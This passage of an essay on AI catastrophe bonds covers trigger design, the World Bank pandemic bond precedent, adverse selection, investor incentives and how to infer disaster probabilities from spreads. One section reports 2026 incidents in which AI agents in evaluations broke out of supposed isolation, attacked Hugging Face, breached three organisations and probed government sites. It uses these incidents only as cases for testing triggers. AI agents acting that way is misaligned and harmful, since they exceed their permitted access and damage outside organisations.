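A bond that requires both a technical event and a court finding of liability may fail to pay in many real disasters. Suppose the technical event occurs in 60% of real disasters, and courts find the developer liable in half of those cases. The bond then pays in only 30% of real disasters. Waiting for a court also means victims lose fast payment, the main advantage of a measured trigger. A contract could reduce this problem by releasing a fifth of the money at once for emergency relief and holding back the rest until the court rules.

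Lawsuits often end in a settlement rather than a court finding. If settlements do not count toward the trigger, the developer and the victims have to fight the case to the end to release the collateral. If they do count, the two sides can agree on a generous sum at the investors' expense. The contract would need someone, perhaps an arbitrator, to decide whether a settlement was reasonable.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

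The main precedent for a measured trigger on a new kind of risk comes from public health. An Ebola epidemic that began in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, and international aid arrived late. In June 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds so that money would reach poor countries automatically in the next outbreak. It also arranged $105 million of swaps, contracts that provided the same protection without a bond. Donor governments paid the premiums.

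The bonds came in two classes. The table combines the launch terms from World Bank (2017) with the modelled risk, pricing and losses from Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*.

| | Class A | Class B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bonds sold | $225 million | $95 million |
| Diseases | Flu, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and related viruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
| Modelled chance of a payout | 4.92% | 9.44% |
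| Expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Spread | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| Principal lost to COVID-19 | 16.67% | 100% |

The multiples were therefore 1.9 and 1.5. The World Bank's terms give slightly lower coupons, 6.5% and 11.1% above the bank lending rate Libor, which would lower the multiples further. Reti and Weil assume that investors would demand multiples of 4 to 6 for AI risk because it is new. Pandemic risk was also new to this market, yet investors ordered far more of the bonds than the World Bank offered. One difference is that AIR Worldwide, a risk modeller, had given them an expected loss to start from.

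AIR also acted as calculation agent, which meant checking World Health Organization (WHO) data against the contract. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus payout:

- The running total of cases had reached at least 250.
- At least 250 people had died in the countries that borrow from the World Bank.
- At least twelve weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- Confirmed cases made up more than 20% of all cases.
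- More than one country had 20 or more deaths.
- Cases in the borrowing countries were growing exponentially, according to AIR's weekly calculation.

*Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (Alloway, 2020) describes a 386-page prospectus in which the thresholds varied by disease. Flu required 5,000 confirmed infections within 42 days, and Ebola required 20 deaths in each of two countries. Some investors asked whether bodies carried across a border would count.

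An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 soon tested this wording. It killed almost 2,300 people. Deaths had reached the level for a 30% payout on Class B by December 2018 and the level for 60% by June 2019. By then, a few cases had also crossed into Uganda. The bonds paid nothing for this outbreak because too few people died outside Congo and the outbreak did not grow at the required rate. The World Bank sent $61.4 million for this outbreak and a smaller one just before it, from a separate cash fund financed by donors.

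COVID-19 met the conditions, but not quickly. AIR first ran the calculation in early April 2020 and found that no payout was due because the growth rate was not positive. Artemis suggested that falling case numbers in China, which counted as a borrowing country, were holding the rate down. In its next report, dated 16 April, AIR found that the growth condition had been met from 31 March. By the time AIR confirmed the payout, almost 150,000 people had died, and more than five weeks had passed since the WHO declared a pandemic. The bonds and swaps paid $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, and on 27 April the World Bank's facility divided it among 64 poor countries.

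Critics blamed the design. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, told Alloway that the triggers had to be late and complicated because investors would not have bought the bonds if a payout had been more likely. Even the trade paper GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*, which defended the wider market, agreed that an Ebola outbreak on this scale should have triggered the bond. An analysis publicised by the London School of Economics found that investors had received $114.5 million by mid-2019, compared with $51.4 million for countries with outbreaks.

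The World Bank's answer on Ebola was that the bonds were meant for outbreaks with a set number of cases or deaths in more than one country, as its head of structured finance, Michael Bennett, explained in a Reuters report by Strohecker. On COVID-19, the World Bank argues that the money came early for the countries concerned, which had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the last condition was met. That share is weaker evidence than it looks, because a country that tests few people reports few cases. The World Bank also puts total premiums at $107.2 million, well below the eventual payout. The LSE figure for the first two years alone is higher, so the two counts must cover different payments.

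The bonds may have paid about as often as investors had reason to expect. *Consider inequality*, a 2020 article on the pandemic, reports that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the criteria. That is about one every seven years, against a modelled chance of about one in eleven for Class B. However, the contract could not pay as quickly as promised. Jim Yong Kim, then the World Bank's president, had told an audience in 2017 that cash would go out "with the first case" of Ebola, but the coronavirus terms ruled out any payment in the first twelve weeks.

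The World Bank did not renew the bonds when they matured in July 2020. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed them with three other global health financing schemes and concluded that flaws and trade-offs in their design had kept all four from delivering the promised results. In the 2026 Ebola outbreak, the World Bank (2026) turned to grants and low-interest finance instead.

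### The draft triggers and the incidents of 2026

AI developers had several accidents in 2026 that can be used to test the draft triggers. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. The access to a Medicare portal is another test case. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer.

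The published accounts describe break-ins but no damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If each developer had sponsored a bond, the drafts would probably have worked as follows, given those facts.

| Draft trigger | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches | Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own losses above $500 million | No | No | No |
| Industry losses above $5 billion | No | No | No |
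| Three organisations entered | No, only one | Yes, if an agency confirms them | Not on its own |
| Modelled losses above $500 million | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The three triggers based on losses would not have paid out, which seems right for a catastrophe bond. The measured trigger would have paid out the full principal for Anthropic's breaches and nothing for Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents worked together against one company. A trigger based on the number of agents involved might have done the reverse. Neither measure is a good guide to damage, and neither can be calibrated against a long record of losses, as wind speed can.

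Even counting three organisations would be difficult. If OpenAI's agents were responsible for the Medicare access, OpenAI's total would rise from one organisation to two, and one more government site could trigger the bond. The parties would then have to settle whether two federal agencies are separate organisations, and whether a model "entered" a portal if it only loaded pages that anyone can see.

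Both the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's breaches began in tests that the developers were running on their own models. Investors might ask to exclude testing accidents because the sponsor controls the tests, but that would exclude the best-documented cases of models attacking outsiders. A better rule would exclude only deliberate or reckless acts, although someone would then have to decide whether a misconfigured test was reckless.

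The trigger also has to allow for delays in discovering and disclosing incidents. A bond on Anthropic that matured on 30 June would have repaid its investors a month before the public learned of breaches that had begun in the spring. The contract would need to hold back part of the collateral for a reporting period after maturity and include a duty to report incidents within days. The delay was shorter in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI says it found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. But under a bond contract, OpenAI would have had a financial interest in what it found.

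### Why no measured trigger has been accepted

Leung and colleagues conclude that AI catastrophe bonds have not formed because there is no accepted measured trigger. They consider a disaster in which one widely used model fails and thousands of companies that depend on it make insurance claims at once. The possible triggers they list include an outage at the provider, the withdrawal of a faulty model version (a rollback) and a suspension of the service. These triggers may not track insured losses closely. A provider might roll back a model as a precaution before anyone has lost money, or a model might cause large losses without an outage by giving subtly wrong answers for months.

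A hurricane bond can use a named storm as its trigger, and the damage a storm does rises with its strength. Leung and colleagues think the failure of a widely used model offers no such outside event and no obvious scale of severity. They expect catastrophe bonds to be the fifth of six arrangements to appear, ahead of only a government backstop. Simpler measures, such as contractual promises from AI providers and pools run by groups of companies, would come earlier. Bonds would become plausible once there were enough incidents to define a trigger.

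To choose a threshold, investors need both the measurement and the loss for the same event, so more incident reports alone would not be enough. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study that matched their list of threats to 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Such a collection can show which kinds of failure are common, but not how often they lead to claims or what the claims cost.

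The lack of a measured trigger is probably only part of the explanation. Most catastrophe bond money now goes into bonds with own-loss triggers, so an insurer with a large book of AI policies could in principle sponsor one without measuring any technical event. But it would need to show investors a claims history, and Leung and colleagues found no AI insurance product with a published claims history. Two of the specialist AI insurers had been selling cover for less than two years. Leung and colleagues also inferred their conclusion from the state of the market and did not survey investors who had turned a bond down. Their conclusion applies less directly to rogue agents or AI-assisted weapons, where the damage might be easy to see and the dispute would be about who or what caused it.

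### What the spread would measure

Investors set the spread by asking how likely they are to lose their money under the contract. That can be very different from the chance of an AI disaster. If every payout takes the whole principal,

chance of a payout = (chance of a disaster × share of disasters that trigger the bond) + (chance of no disaster × chance of a false alarm that triggers it).

Suppose investors put the chance of a real AI disaster at 2% a year and want a multiple of 4. The next table applies these assumptions to three contracts. The figures in the middle columns are invented, except the 30% for the escrow design, which comes from the earlier example.

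| Contract | Disasters that trigger the bond | Yearly chance of a false alarm | Yearly chance of a payout | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court award before the bond matures | 20% | 0% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Measured technical event | 60% | 1% | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| Escrow, then court finding | 30% | 0% | 0.6% | 2.4% |

The investors hold the same view of AI in every row, but the highest spread is more than five times the lowest. An agency that took 1.6% as the price of AI risk would conclude that the danger was small, but the figure is low mostly because courts are slow. With the measured trigger, nearly half the chance of a payout comes from incidents that are not disasters.

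The pandemic bonds behaved in this way once COVID-19 began to spread. In the last week of February 2020, buyers were offering 45 to 55 cents on the dollar for Class B, according to Artemis, and by 2 March some bids had fallen to 5 cents. Bids for Class A on some price sheets were still 75 to 80 cents. Both classes covered the same virus, but Class A could lose at most 16.67% of its principal to a coronavirus. The Class A bids were below the 83 cents that would remain after that loss, so buyers were also allowing for something else, perhaps a flu pandemic or the difficulty of reselling the bond.

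An agency could more easily separate the effect of the trigger's wording on the spread from the effect of the risk if it kept the contract unchanged for several years. A looser trigger then couldn't explain a rise in the spread, although a change in how courts or investigators applied the trigger still might. The agency could also ask a developer to sell two bonds on the same day, one with a measured trigger and one with escrow and a court finding. If only the spread on the measured bond rose later, investors would probably be worried about false alarms. A rise in both spreads would be better evidence that investors had become more worried about AI.

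## Who would issue and buy the bonds

An agency can compare the spreads on two contracts only if a developer sponsors them and investors buy them. Neither is likely to happen on a useful scale without pressure or help from a government.

### Why developers have little reason to sponsor a bond

In the twelve months to June 2026, a record 78 sponsors used the market, according to Reinsurance News. Aon's *ILS Becomes ‘Foundational Reinsurance Capital’ as Sector Reaches New Heights* (2026) put the amount they raised at $24.9 billion. Insurers accounted for 65% of the total, reinsurers for 17% and governments for 16%. Companies outside these groups, which would include frontier developers, accounted for only 1.5%. Frontier developers are also few. Reti and Weil assumed five, while Guy Carpenter's *July 1, 2026 reinsurance renewals* (2026) counted 58 sponsors in the first half of 2026. If two of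 the five developers declined to issue bonds, the agency would have no price for 40% of developers.

An insurer buys cover because one bad hurricane season could ruin it. An AI developer has less reason to. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion sponsors a $100 million bond at a spread of 10%, with an expected loss of 2%. It pays $10 million a year and recovers $2 million a year on average. It could cover a $200 million loss from a disaster without the bond. A $500 billion loss would bankrupt it even with the bond, and the $100 million would go to victims or creditors. Its shareholders get little for the extra $8 million a year in either case.

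Limited liability makes this worse, because shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. In the larger disaster they lose $50 billion, a tenth of the damage. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages it might owe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists being judgment-proof among the reasons companies take too little care, along with the expectation of a government rescue, the race for market share, and overconfidence. Trout considers overconfidence common in a young industry with many venture-backed startups. All of these probably reduce the demand for cover as well. A founder who puts the yearly chance of a disaster at one in ten thousand will not want to pay 10% for protection against it.

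The unsettled law on AI harm weakens demand further. A developer that expects to win half the lawsuits after a disaster will value cover at about half what it would if it expected to lose them all. It has even less reason to sponsor a bond that pays victims directly after a technical event, because it would be funding compensation it might never have owed.

AI developers hold little insurance today. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites reports that OpenAI has about $300 million of cover. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own balance sheet and was reportedly considering using investors' money for future ones. The lawsuits CSIS describes concern matters such as copyright and a teenager's suicide, so these figures are weak evidence of how much cover developers have for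 catastrophes. But a company that can pay a $1.5 billion settlement does not need a $100 million bond to survive a $100 million loss.

Insurers could sponsor AI bonds instead of developers if they had sold enough AI cover to want to pass on some of the risk. But more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. State insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests by April 2026, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. CSIS thinks insurers are mostly securing the option to exclude this damage, so some may never use it. Specialist insurers do sell explicit AI cover, but they usually limit it to $25 million to $50 million per customer.

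An insurer that excludes AI losses has no AI risk to pass on to bond investors, while one whose policies don't mention AI may have a large exposure that it hasn't measured. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that most of the risk from AI agents currently sits in policies that don't mention AI.

### What developers could use instead

Even a developer that wanted catastrophe cover might not choose a bond. The table compares its options, including what an agency could learn from each.

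| Arrangement | Who pays for a disaster | What the developer pays | What an agency learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-insurance | The developer, until its money runs out | No premium | Nothing about the risk |
| Industry mutual | All the member developers | Contributions, and scrutiny by rivals | How members rate each other, if they share it |
| Reinsurance | Reinsurers | A premium, usually renewed each year | A price, but in a private contract |
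| Government cover | Taxpayers, above some threshold | A fee or nothing | Nothing new, because the government sets the fee |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | A spread on fully collateralised cover | A price from outside investors |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer owned by its customers, as the most promising option. The nuclear industry has one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the paper says has played a large part in the industry's self-regulation. AI developers understand each other's models better than bond investors do, and members of a mutual would have a reason to check on each other because they would pay for each other's disasters. They could also fund safety research that no developer would pay for alone. A mutual doesn't have to hold the whole payout in advance, as a bond does, so its cover could be cheaper.

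However, a mutual of five members cannot spread a loss very far. A $10 billion disaster would cost each of them $2 billion. The mutual might also be a poor source of prices for a government. The members would learn which of them was most dangerous, but if the government based its fee on the risk they reported, they would all gain by reporting a low figure.

Trout recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks only, designed so that developers form a mutual or a specialised insurer. He would not let them meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the one company it covers. A developer with its own captive would still bear its own losses.

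Government cover can remove the demand for other kinds of cover. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop for catastrophic AI losses, modelled on the nuclear scheme. If the backstop covered losses from too low a level or cost too little, no developer would pay investors 10% for the same protection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* contrasts the nuclear scheme, which has earned the US government a modest surplus, with the terrorism programme, which it describes as a straight subsidy that may have made policyholders less careful. An agency that wanted to learn from bond prices would have to leave a layer of losses for the bonds to cover.

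### Adverse selection

Investors cannot see developers' unpublished test results, records of minor incidents or unreleased models. CSIS reports that generative AI fails outright on three of the insurance industry's nine criteria for insurability, and it considers this information gap the most fundamental of the failures.

This gap affects which developers would sponsor a bond. Imagine five developers that privately know the expected losses on their bonds to be 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Investors know only the average, 3%, and want a spread of twice the expected loss, so they ask every developer for 6%. Each developer is willing to pay up to three times its own expected loss. The safest will pay no more than 3%, so it drops out. The average among the remaining four is 3.5%, so investors raise the spread to 7%. The developer at 2% will pay no more than 6%, so it drops out too. The average is now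 4%, and the spread settles at 8%.

This is adverse selection. The safest developers know that a common price overcharges them, so they leave, which raises the price for the rest. If developers would pay at most 2.2 times their expected loss, they would keep leaving until only the riskiest was left, paying 10%. An agency that saw the 8% spread and correctly divided it by 2 would get an expected loss of 4%, which is right for the three developers still selling bonds but too high for the industry as a whole.

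The example assumes that developers know their own risk. If their founders are as overconfident as Trout suggests, some developers that refuse to sponsor a bond will be dangerous but believe they are safe. An agency should therefore not treat a refusal as strong evidence that a developer is either safe or dangerous.

Investors can respond by asking for a higher spread from everyone or by not buying. Their current choices suggest that many would not buy. Aon's *ILS Annual Report* (2025) found that 93% of new issuance in the year to June 2025 covered North American risks, and it attributes this concentration to investors' familiarity with the models and loss data. The consulting firm Milliman's *Non-NatCat insurance-linked securities* observes that investors are far more likely to add a new risk if someone has measured it in terms they already use. Investors also worry that they will be unable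 to sell at a fair price when losses take years to estimate.

### Whether bonds can replace audits

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that bonds cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits because investors know less about the risk than AI companies do. The case for price discovery assumes that many people each know something about a risk and that trading combines what they know. Hurricane investors fit this description fairly well. With frontier AI, a few companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, and they would be selling the risk rather than buying the bonds. The argument is a serious one, although the paper's lead author, Cristian Trout, works for a specialist AI insurer that could gain if governments relied on underwriting.

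Supporters of price discovery can reply that bonds can be useful alongside audits. An auditor might report that a developer has fixed 40 of 50 security flaws, but investors still have to work out how much the other ten raise the yearly chance of a disaster. If they think the auditor is too lenient, they can ask for a higher spread than its rating would suggest. Not every investor has to be an expert, because a few well-informed funds can move the spread if they are prepared to buy, or refuse, enough of the bond.

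I would put most weight on the last part of this reply, because without informed funds the spread would mostly repeat the audit.

 It also depends on whether any fund would find it worthwhile to become informed.

### What research is worth to one investor

Suppose a fund buys $5 million of one AI bond. Its analysts estimate the expected loss at 2% a year, but it is really 3%. Discovering the error before buying would have saved the fund an average of $50,000 a year (1% of $5 million), or $150,000 over a three-year term.

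*Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the necessary assessment costly but gives no figure. Three specialists, each paid $300,000 a year, would cost $300,000 for four months of work, twice what the fund could gain. The fund would do better to skip the research and either demand a wide margin for error or buy something else.

Twenty such funds would hold a whole $100 million bond. Together they would gain $3 million over three years from correcting the error, ten times the cost of one assessment. But each fund would prefer another to pay for the assessment, because if one fund paid and its orders moved the spread, the other nineteen would benefit without paying.

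Research pays in the hurricane market because the sums are larger and the same work applies to many bonds. A one-point error across Fermat's $11 billion portfolio would cost it $110 million a year. Research could pay in an AI market too if the market grew large enough. At $3 billion, the lower end of what Reti and Weil think possible with compulsory cover, a fund with 5% of the market would have $150 million at stake and could gain $1.5 million a year by correcting a one-point error. Prices would therefore be least informative in the first years, while the market was small and an agency had little other information about the risk.

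### How a new bond gets its spread

The sponsor's bank first announces a target size and a range of possible spreads, known as guidance. Investors reply with the amount they would buy and the lowest spread they would accept. The bank may then revise the range or the size before it picks one spread that attracts enough orders. Every buyer receives that spread, including those who would have accepted less.

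Here is an invented set of orders for a $100 million AI bond with guidance of 9% to 10%.

| Lowest spread accepted | Orders at that level | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8.5% | $30 million | $30 million |
| 9% | $40 million | $70 million |
| 9.5% | $30 million | $100 million |
| 10% | $50 million | $150 million |

The bond sells at 9.5%. Without the fund providing the first $30 million, the bank would have had to offer 10%, even though nobody had changed their mind about AI. In a market with few buyers, people can mistake the effect of one fund's absence for a change in risk.

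Strong demand does not always lower the spread, because an issuer can use it to sell a larger bond instead. In examples from Aon, the insurer QBE sold a $250 million bond at 4%, below its initial guidance, while Mapfre Re used some of the demand to raise its bond from $100 million to $125 million and paid 5%, at the lower end of its guidance. An agency would learn more from the full list of orders, with the names removed, than from the final spread. The list would show, for example, if half the investors would accept 6% and the other half wanted 15%.

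Spreads also depend on how much cash the funds have to invest. Swiss Re's *ILS market insights* (2026) reports that spreads in the first half of 2026 returned to their lows from before Hurricane Ian in 2022. Artemis' *Bid-heavy demand, tightening cat bond spreads persisted in secondary market* cites Swiss Re's view that changes in average yields during 2025 closely reflected how much cash investors had and the supply of bonds. An AI bond sold in mid-2026 would probably have had a lower spread than the same bond sold when spreads peaked in 2023, even if investors had thought the danger was the same.

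### Prices after the sale

After the sale, an agency could follow the bonds' indicative prices, which are mostly dealers' estimates rather than the prices of actual trades. Funds use the dealers' pricing sheets to value their holdings. Mariagiovanna Guatteri, who runs Swiss Re's ILS investment adviser, calls the sheets "the cornerstone of our market" in Artemis' *Market makers* (2025).

The market has no market makers, which are dealers that stand ready to buy and sell with their own money. *Trading and liquidity in the catastrophe bond market* (Herrmann and Hibbeln, 2023) studied reported trades and found that brokers who hold no bonds themselves dominate the market. A seller has to wait until a broker finds a buyer. The paper also found that bonds with a low risk of loss or close to maturity are easiest to trade, so a new and risky AI bond would probably be among the hardest.

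Investors traded about $2 billion to $3 billion of catastrophe bonds in the first half of 2025, according to Aon, excluding trades between related funds. That was only 4% to 6% of the $54 billion outstanding at the end of June. At that rate, $4 million to $6 million of a $100 million AI bond would trade in six months, perhaps in only one or two trades.

Quotes can also be consistently too high or too low. Aon reports that as summer approached in 2025, investors with spare cash paid well above dealers' quoted prices. Willard (2026) reports in *Secondary cat bond trading rebounds in H1 2026 as buyers outpace sellers* that trading recovered in the first half of 2026 but buyers still outnumbered sellers.

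After an alarming AI incident, the imbalance would probably reverse. Chin Liu, a portfolio manager at Amundi US, told the conference where Guatteri spoke that when money is leaving the funds, "nobody has any additional capacity". Dealers would then have to estimate the price of an AI bond without recent trades. An agency should record whether each price it receives comes from a trade, a firm offer or an estimate. It could also ask developers to sell a small bond every six months instead of a larger one every three years. Each sale would produce a new price that investors had paid, but the legal and banking costs would be higher.

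### Compulsory cover

Requiring developers to buy cover would address their weak demand and keep the safest from dropping out. In the adverse selection example, all five would remain and the average expected loss would stay at 3%. But a general requirement to insure might not produce any bonds, because developers could join a mutual instead, probably at lower cost. An agency that wanted a market price would have to require bonds specifically.

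Such a requirement would be expensive. If five developers each sold a $100 million bond at 10% with an expected loss of 2%, together they would pay investors $40 million a year more than they recovered on average. That would pay for about 130 specialists at the salary assumed above. The comparison is not exact, because the $40 million also buys protection for victims, but the expense is a reason to keep compulsory bonds small. However, the smaller the bonds are, the less reason investors have to research the risk.

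A developer that must sell a bond also can't easily refuse a high spread. If nobody buys the bond at any spread, the agency has to either stop the developer from operating or waive the requirement. The law would need to specify which in advance, because a developer that expected a waiver would have little reason to make its bond attractive to investors.

Changes in liability law could increase demand for cover without requiring developers to buy a particular product. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* discusses strict liability for certain catastrophic harms, under which victims would not have to prove carelessness, and a rule making the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt developer still owed. That rule would give developers a reason to insist that their competitors held enough cover, but they might arrange it through a mutual instead of bonds.

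### Standard contracts and pooled bonds

Standard contracts would make the bonds cheaper to sell and to study. Brad Adderley, the Appleby lawyer, says in Mondaq's *Record H1'26 Cat Bond Issuance Driven By Rising Sponsor Comfort* (2026) that simpler documents and market language now give first-time sponsors a clearer idea of what to expect. If all AI bonds used the same contract, an investor could study the trigger once and apply that work to every developer, but would still have to assess each developer's models, which is likely to cost more than studying the trigger.

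Several developers could also pool their risk in one larger bond. Aon recorded the first catastrophe bond with two sponsors in the year to June 2025, which is a small precedent. A larger bond would be easier to trade and would attract funds that ignore small deals. The drawback is that investors would set one spread for the whole group, as with Reti and Weil's single pool of collateral.

The same five developers could share a $500 million bond in which a disaster at any one of them can cost investors only a fifth of the principal. The average expected loss is 3%, so at a multiple of 2 the spread is 6%. If the safest developer becomes careless and its expected loss rises from 1% to 3%, the average rises only to 3.4% and the spread to 6.8%. The agency can see that the risk has risen, but not which developer is responsible.

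Pooling also doesn't increase the incentive to research individual developers. A fund with $25 million in a pool of five developers has $5 million exposed to each, so correcting a one-percentage-point error about one developer's risk is still worth $50,000 a year. Correcting the same error about all five, for example by finding that models are better at cyberattacks than investors had thought, is worth $250,000. A pooled bond would therefore be more useful for setting the industry's total charge than for dividing it among developers. The agency could divide the charge using audit scores, or ask the bank to sell five separate notes under one set of documents.

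### Publishing the research

Public disclosure is the most direct way to reduce the cost of research, because every investor could then use the same assessment. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents and licensed independent organisations to check companies' claims about their AI systems. If an agency paid $300,000 for an assessment of each of the five developers and published the results, it would spend $1.5 million in total, far less than the $40 million a year in the compulsory bond example.

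The risk is that every investor would then rely on the same report. Commissioning three independent assessments of each developer would cost $4.5 million and would at least show investors where experts disagreed. Some of the most relevant results would have to stay secret, so investors would see only summary scores and have to decide how far to trust them.

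## Reading a probability out of the spread

An agency that sees an AI catastrophe bond sell at a spread of 12% knows what the cover costs, but it still has to work out what yearly chance of a payout the investors had in mind. Part of the 12% makes up for the investors' expected loss. The rest, which insurers call the load, is what investors charge for taking the risk at all. So

expected loss = spread − load,

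and the agency has to estimate the load from other bonds. It could proceed as follows:

1. Find the spread that investors require today. For a new bond, this is the spread at the sale. For an older one, the agency has to calculate it from the current price.
2. Collect the spreads and expected losses of other catastrophe bonds that sold in the same months and carry a similar level of risk.
3. Use them to estimate the load, either as a multiple or with a formula.
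4. Take the load out of the AI bond's spread, which leaves the expected loss.
5. Divide the expected loss by the share of principal that an average payout takes. The result is the yearly chance of a payout.

The last step matters when a payout can be partial. Tomunen (2019), in *Failure to Share Natural Disaster Risk*, studied 675 natural-disaster bonds with an average expected loss of 2.3% a year and an average chance of some loss of 3.2%. A payout on such a bond would therefore take about 72% of the principal. If an AI bond pays all or nothing, its expected loss equals its chance of a payout. The agency would then have to correct for false alarms and for disasters that the trigger misses.

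Most of the difficulty is in the third step.

### What the load pays for

The bonds in Tomunen's sample had an average spread of 7.3%, so the load was about 5 points, more than twice the expected loss. Investors charge this load because they dislike losing money at a bad time, may be unable to sell the bond when they want to, and may distrust the modeller's figures, especially for a new kind of risk. Catastrophe bond funds also have limited capital, and they charge more when sponsors want more cover than the funds can easily provide.

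The table splits the same 12% spread in two invented ways, in percentage points.

| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Losing money at a bad time | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Difficulty of selling | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Novelty | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Scarce capital | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Spread | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The agency cannot tell from the price of a single bond which column is right. Research on natural-disaster bonds gives some idea of how large each part is. The difficulty of selling a bond seems to have surprisingly little effect on its load. Tomunen found that differences in how easily bonds traded explained little of the difference in their loads, even though a given bond did not trade at all in 38% of the quarters examined.

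Tomunen also tested whether the load was a hidden expected loss, added because investors thought the modellers were too optimistic. Actual losses were close to the modellers' predictions. If the whole load had been expected loss, the chance of losses as low as those that occurred would have been only 2.4%. Nobody can run this test for AI until AI bonds have existed for years and some have paid out.

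### Risk-neutral probability

Economists have a standard way to describe the part of the load that comes from losing money at a bad time. Let p be the real yearly chance of a disaster that takes all the principal. Let k be the value to the investor of an extra dollar in the disaster, relative to its value in an ordinary year. If the disaster leaves the investor poorer, each remaining dollar matters more and k is above 1.

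For each dollar of principal, the investor receives the spread s whether or not the disaster happens, and loses the dollar if it does. Counting every dollar at its value to the investor, the spread is worth s × (1 − p + pk) and the possible loss is worth pk. The investor is just willing to buy when the two are equal, which gives

s = pk / (1 − p + pk).

The right-hand side is the risk-neutral probability, the chance of disaster that the price would imply if investors wanted no reward for bearing risk. It equals the real probability p when k is 1. When k is above 1, it is higher than p, because the price reflects how much the disaster would hurt as well as how likely it is.

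The table assumes that the load has no other parts.

| Value of a dollar in the disaster (k) | Spread if the real chance is 2% | Real chance if the spread is 12% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| 6 | 10.9% | 2.2% |

An investor with savings spread across the whole economy should have a k of about 1 for hurricanes. A hurricane can cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but the world's financial assets are worth hundreds of trillions. Tomunen looked at 66 years of data from 13 developed countries and could not detect a systematic effect of natural disasters on economic growth, consumption, house prices or share prices. If such investors set the price of catastrophe bonds, the spread would roughly equal the expected loss.

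Tomunen argues that specialist funds set the price of catastrophe bonds. A fund that holds little else becomes poorer when a hurricane hits Florida, so it demands a higher spread on any bond that would lose money along with the rest of its portfolio. His measure of how closely each bond moves with the specialists' portfolio explained 71% of the variation in loads, the part of the spread above expected losses, between 2003 and 2018. He used only bonds covering a single type of disaster in one region, because he could not tell how much each disaster contributed to the risk of the others.

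### AI disasters and AI shares

A disaster that triggered an AI bond would probably also lower the price of AI shares, as Reti and Weil noted in AI Frontiers, so k would be above 1 for investors who own those shares.

Suppose an investor has 40% of their wealth in companies that depend on AI, and a disaster halves the value of those shares. The investor loses 20% of their wealth. In a common model, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to wealth raised to the power −γ, where γ measures risk aversion. With γ = 5, k is 0.8 to the power −5, or about 3. A real chance of 2% would then appear in the price as almost 6%, before any charge for novelty or scarce capital.

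A specialist catastrophe bond fund might price the same bond quite differently. It owns hurricane and earthquake bonds and probably few AI shares. AI disasters are unrelated to hurricanes and earthquakes, so a small AI bond would add little to the fund's overall risk, and Tomunen's model predicts that the fund would charge a small load for it. But many of the fund's clients are pension funds, which own plenty of shares and might withdraw money from the catastrophe bond fund after a crash in AI stocks.

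The agency should therefore find out who bought the bond. If a specialist fund with a k of 1.2 set the price, and the load had no other parts, a 6% spread would imply a real probability of 5.1%. If the buyer was a general hedge fund with a k of 3, the same spread would imply 2.1%. A change of buyers between two sales could also move the spread, even if neither group had changed its view of AI risk.

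### Betting against technology stocks

Reti and Weil propose hedging by shorting technology stocks. An investor borrows the shares, sells them and buys them back later, making money if the price falls in the meantime.

Suppose a fund holds $10 million of an AI bond with a 12% spread and a 2% yearly chance of losing everything. If AI shares would fall by 40% in a disaster that triggers the bond, the fund needs to short $25 million of them to make back its $10 million. In an ordinary year when the shares rise by 20%, the fund loses $5 million on the short position, more than four times the $1.2 million it earns from the spread.

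The hedge is also expensive on average. After expected losses, the bond earns the fund $1 million a year more than cash would. If AI shares earn an average of 4 percentage points a year more than cash, shorting $25 million of them costs $1 million a year, so the hedged fund earns no more than it would from Treasury bills. To earn more, it would have to hedge less or ask for a spread above 12%. Hedging therefore doesn't bring the spread down to the expected loss, because the fund pays other investors to take the risk of losing money at a bad time and passes that cost on to the developer.

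An investor who already owns AI shares can hedge more simply by selling some of them, but gives up the return those shares would have earned.

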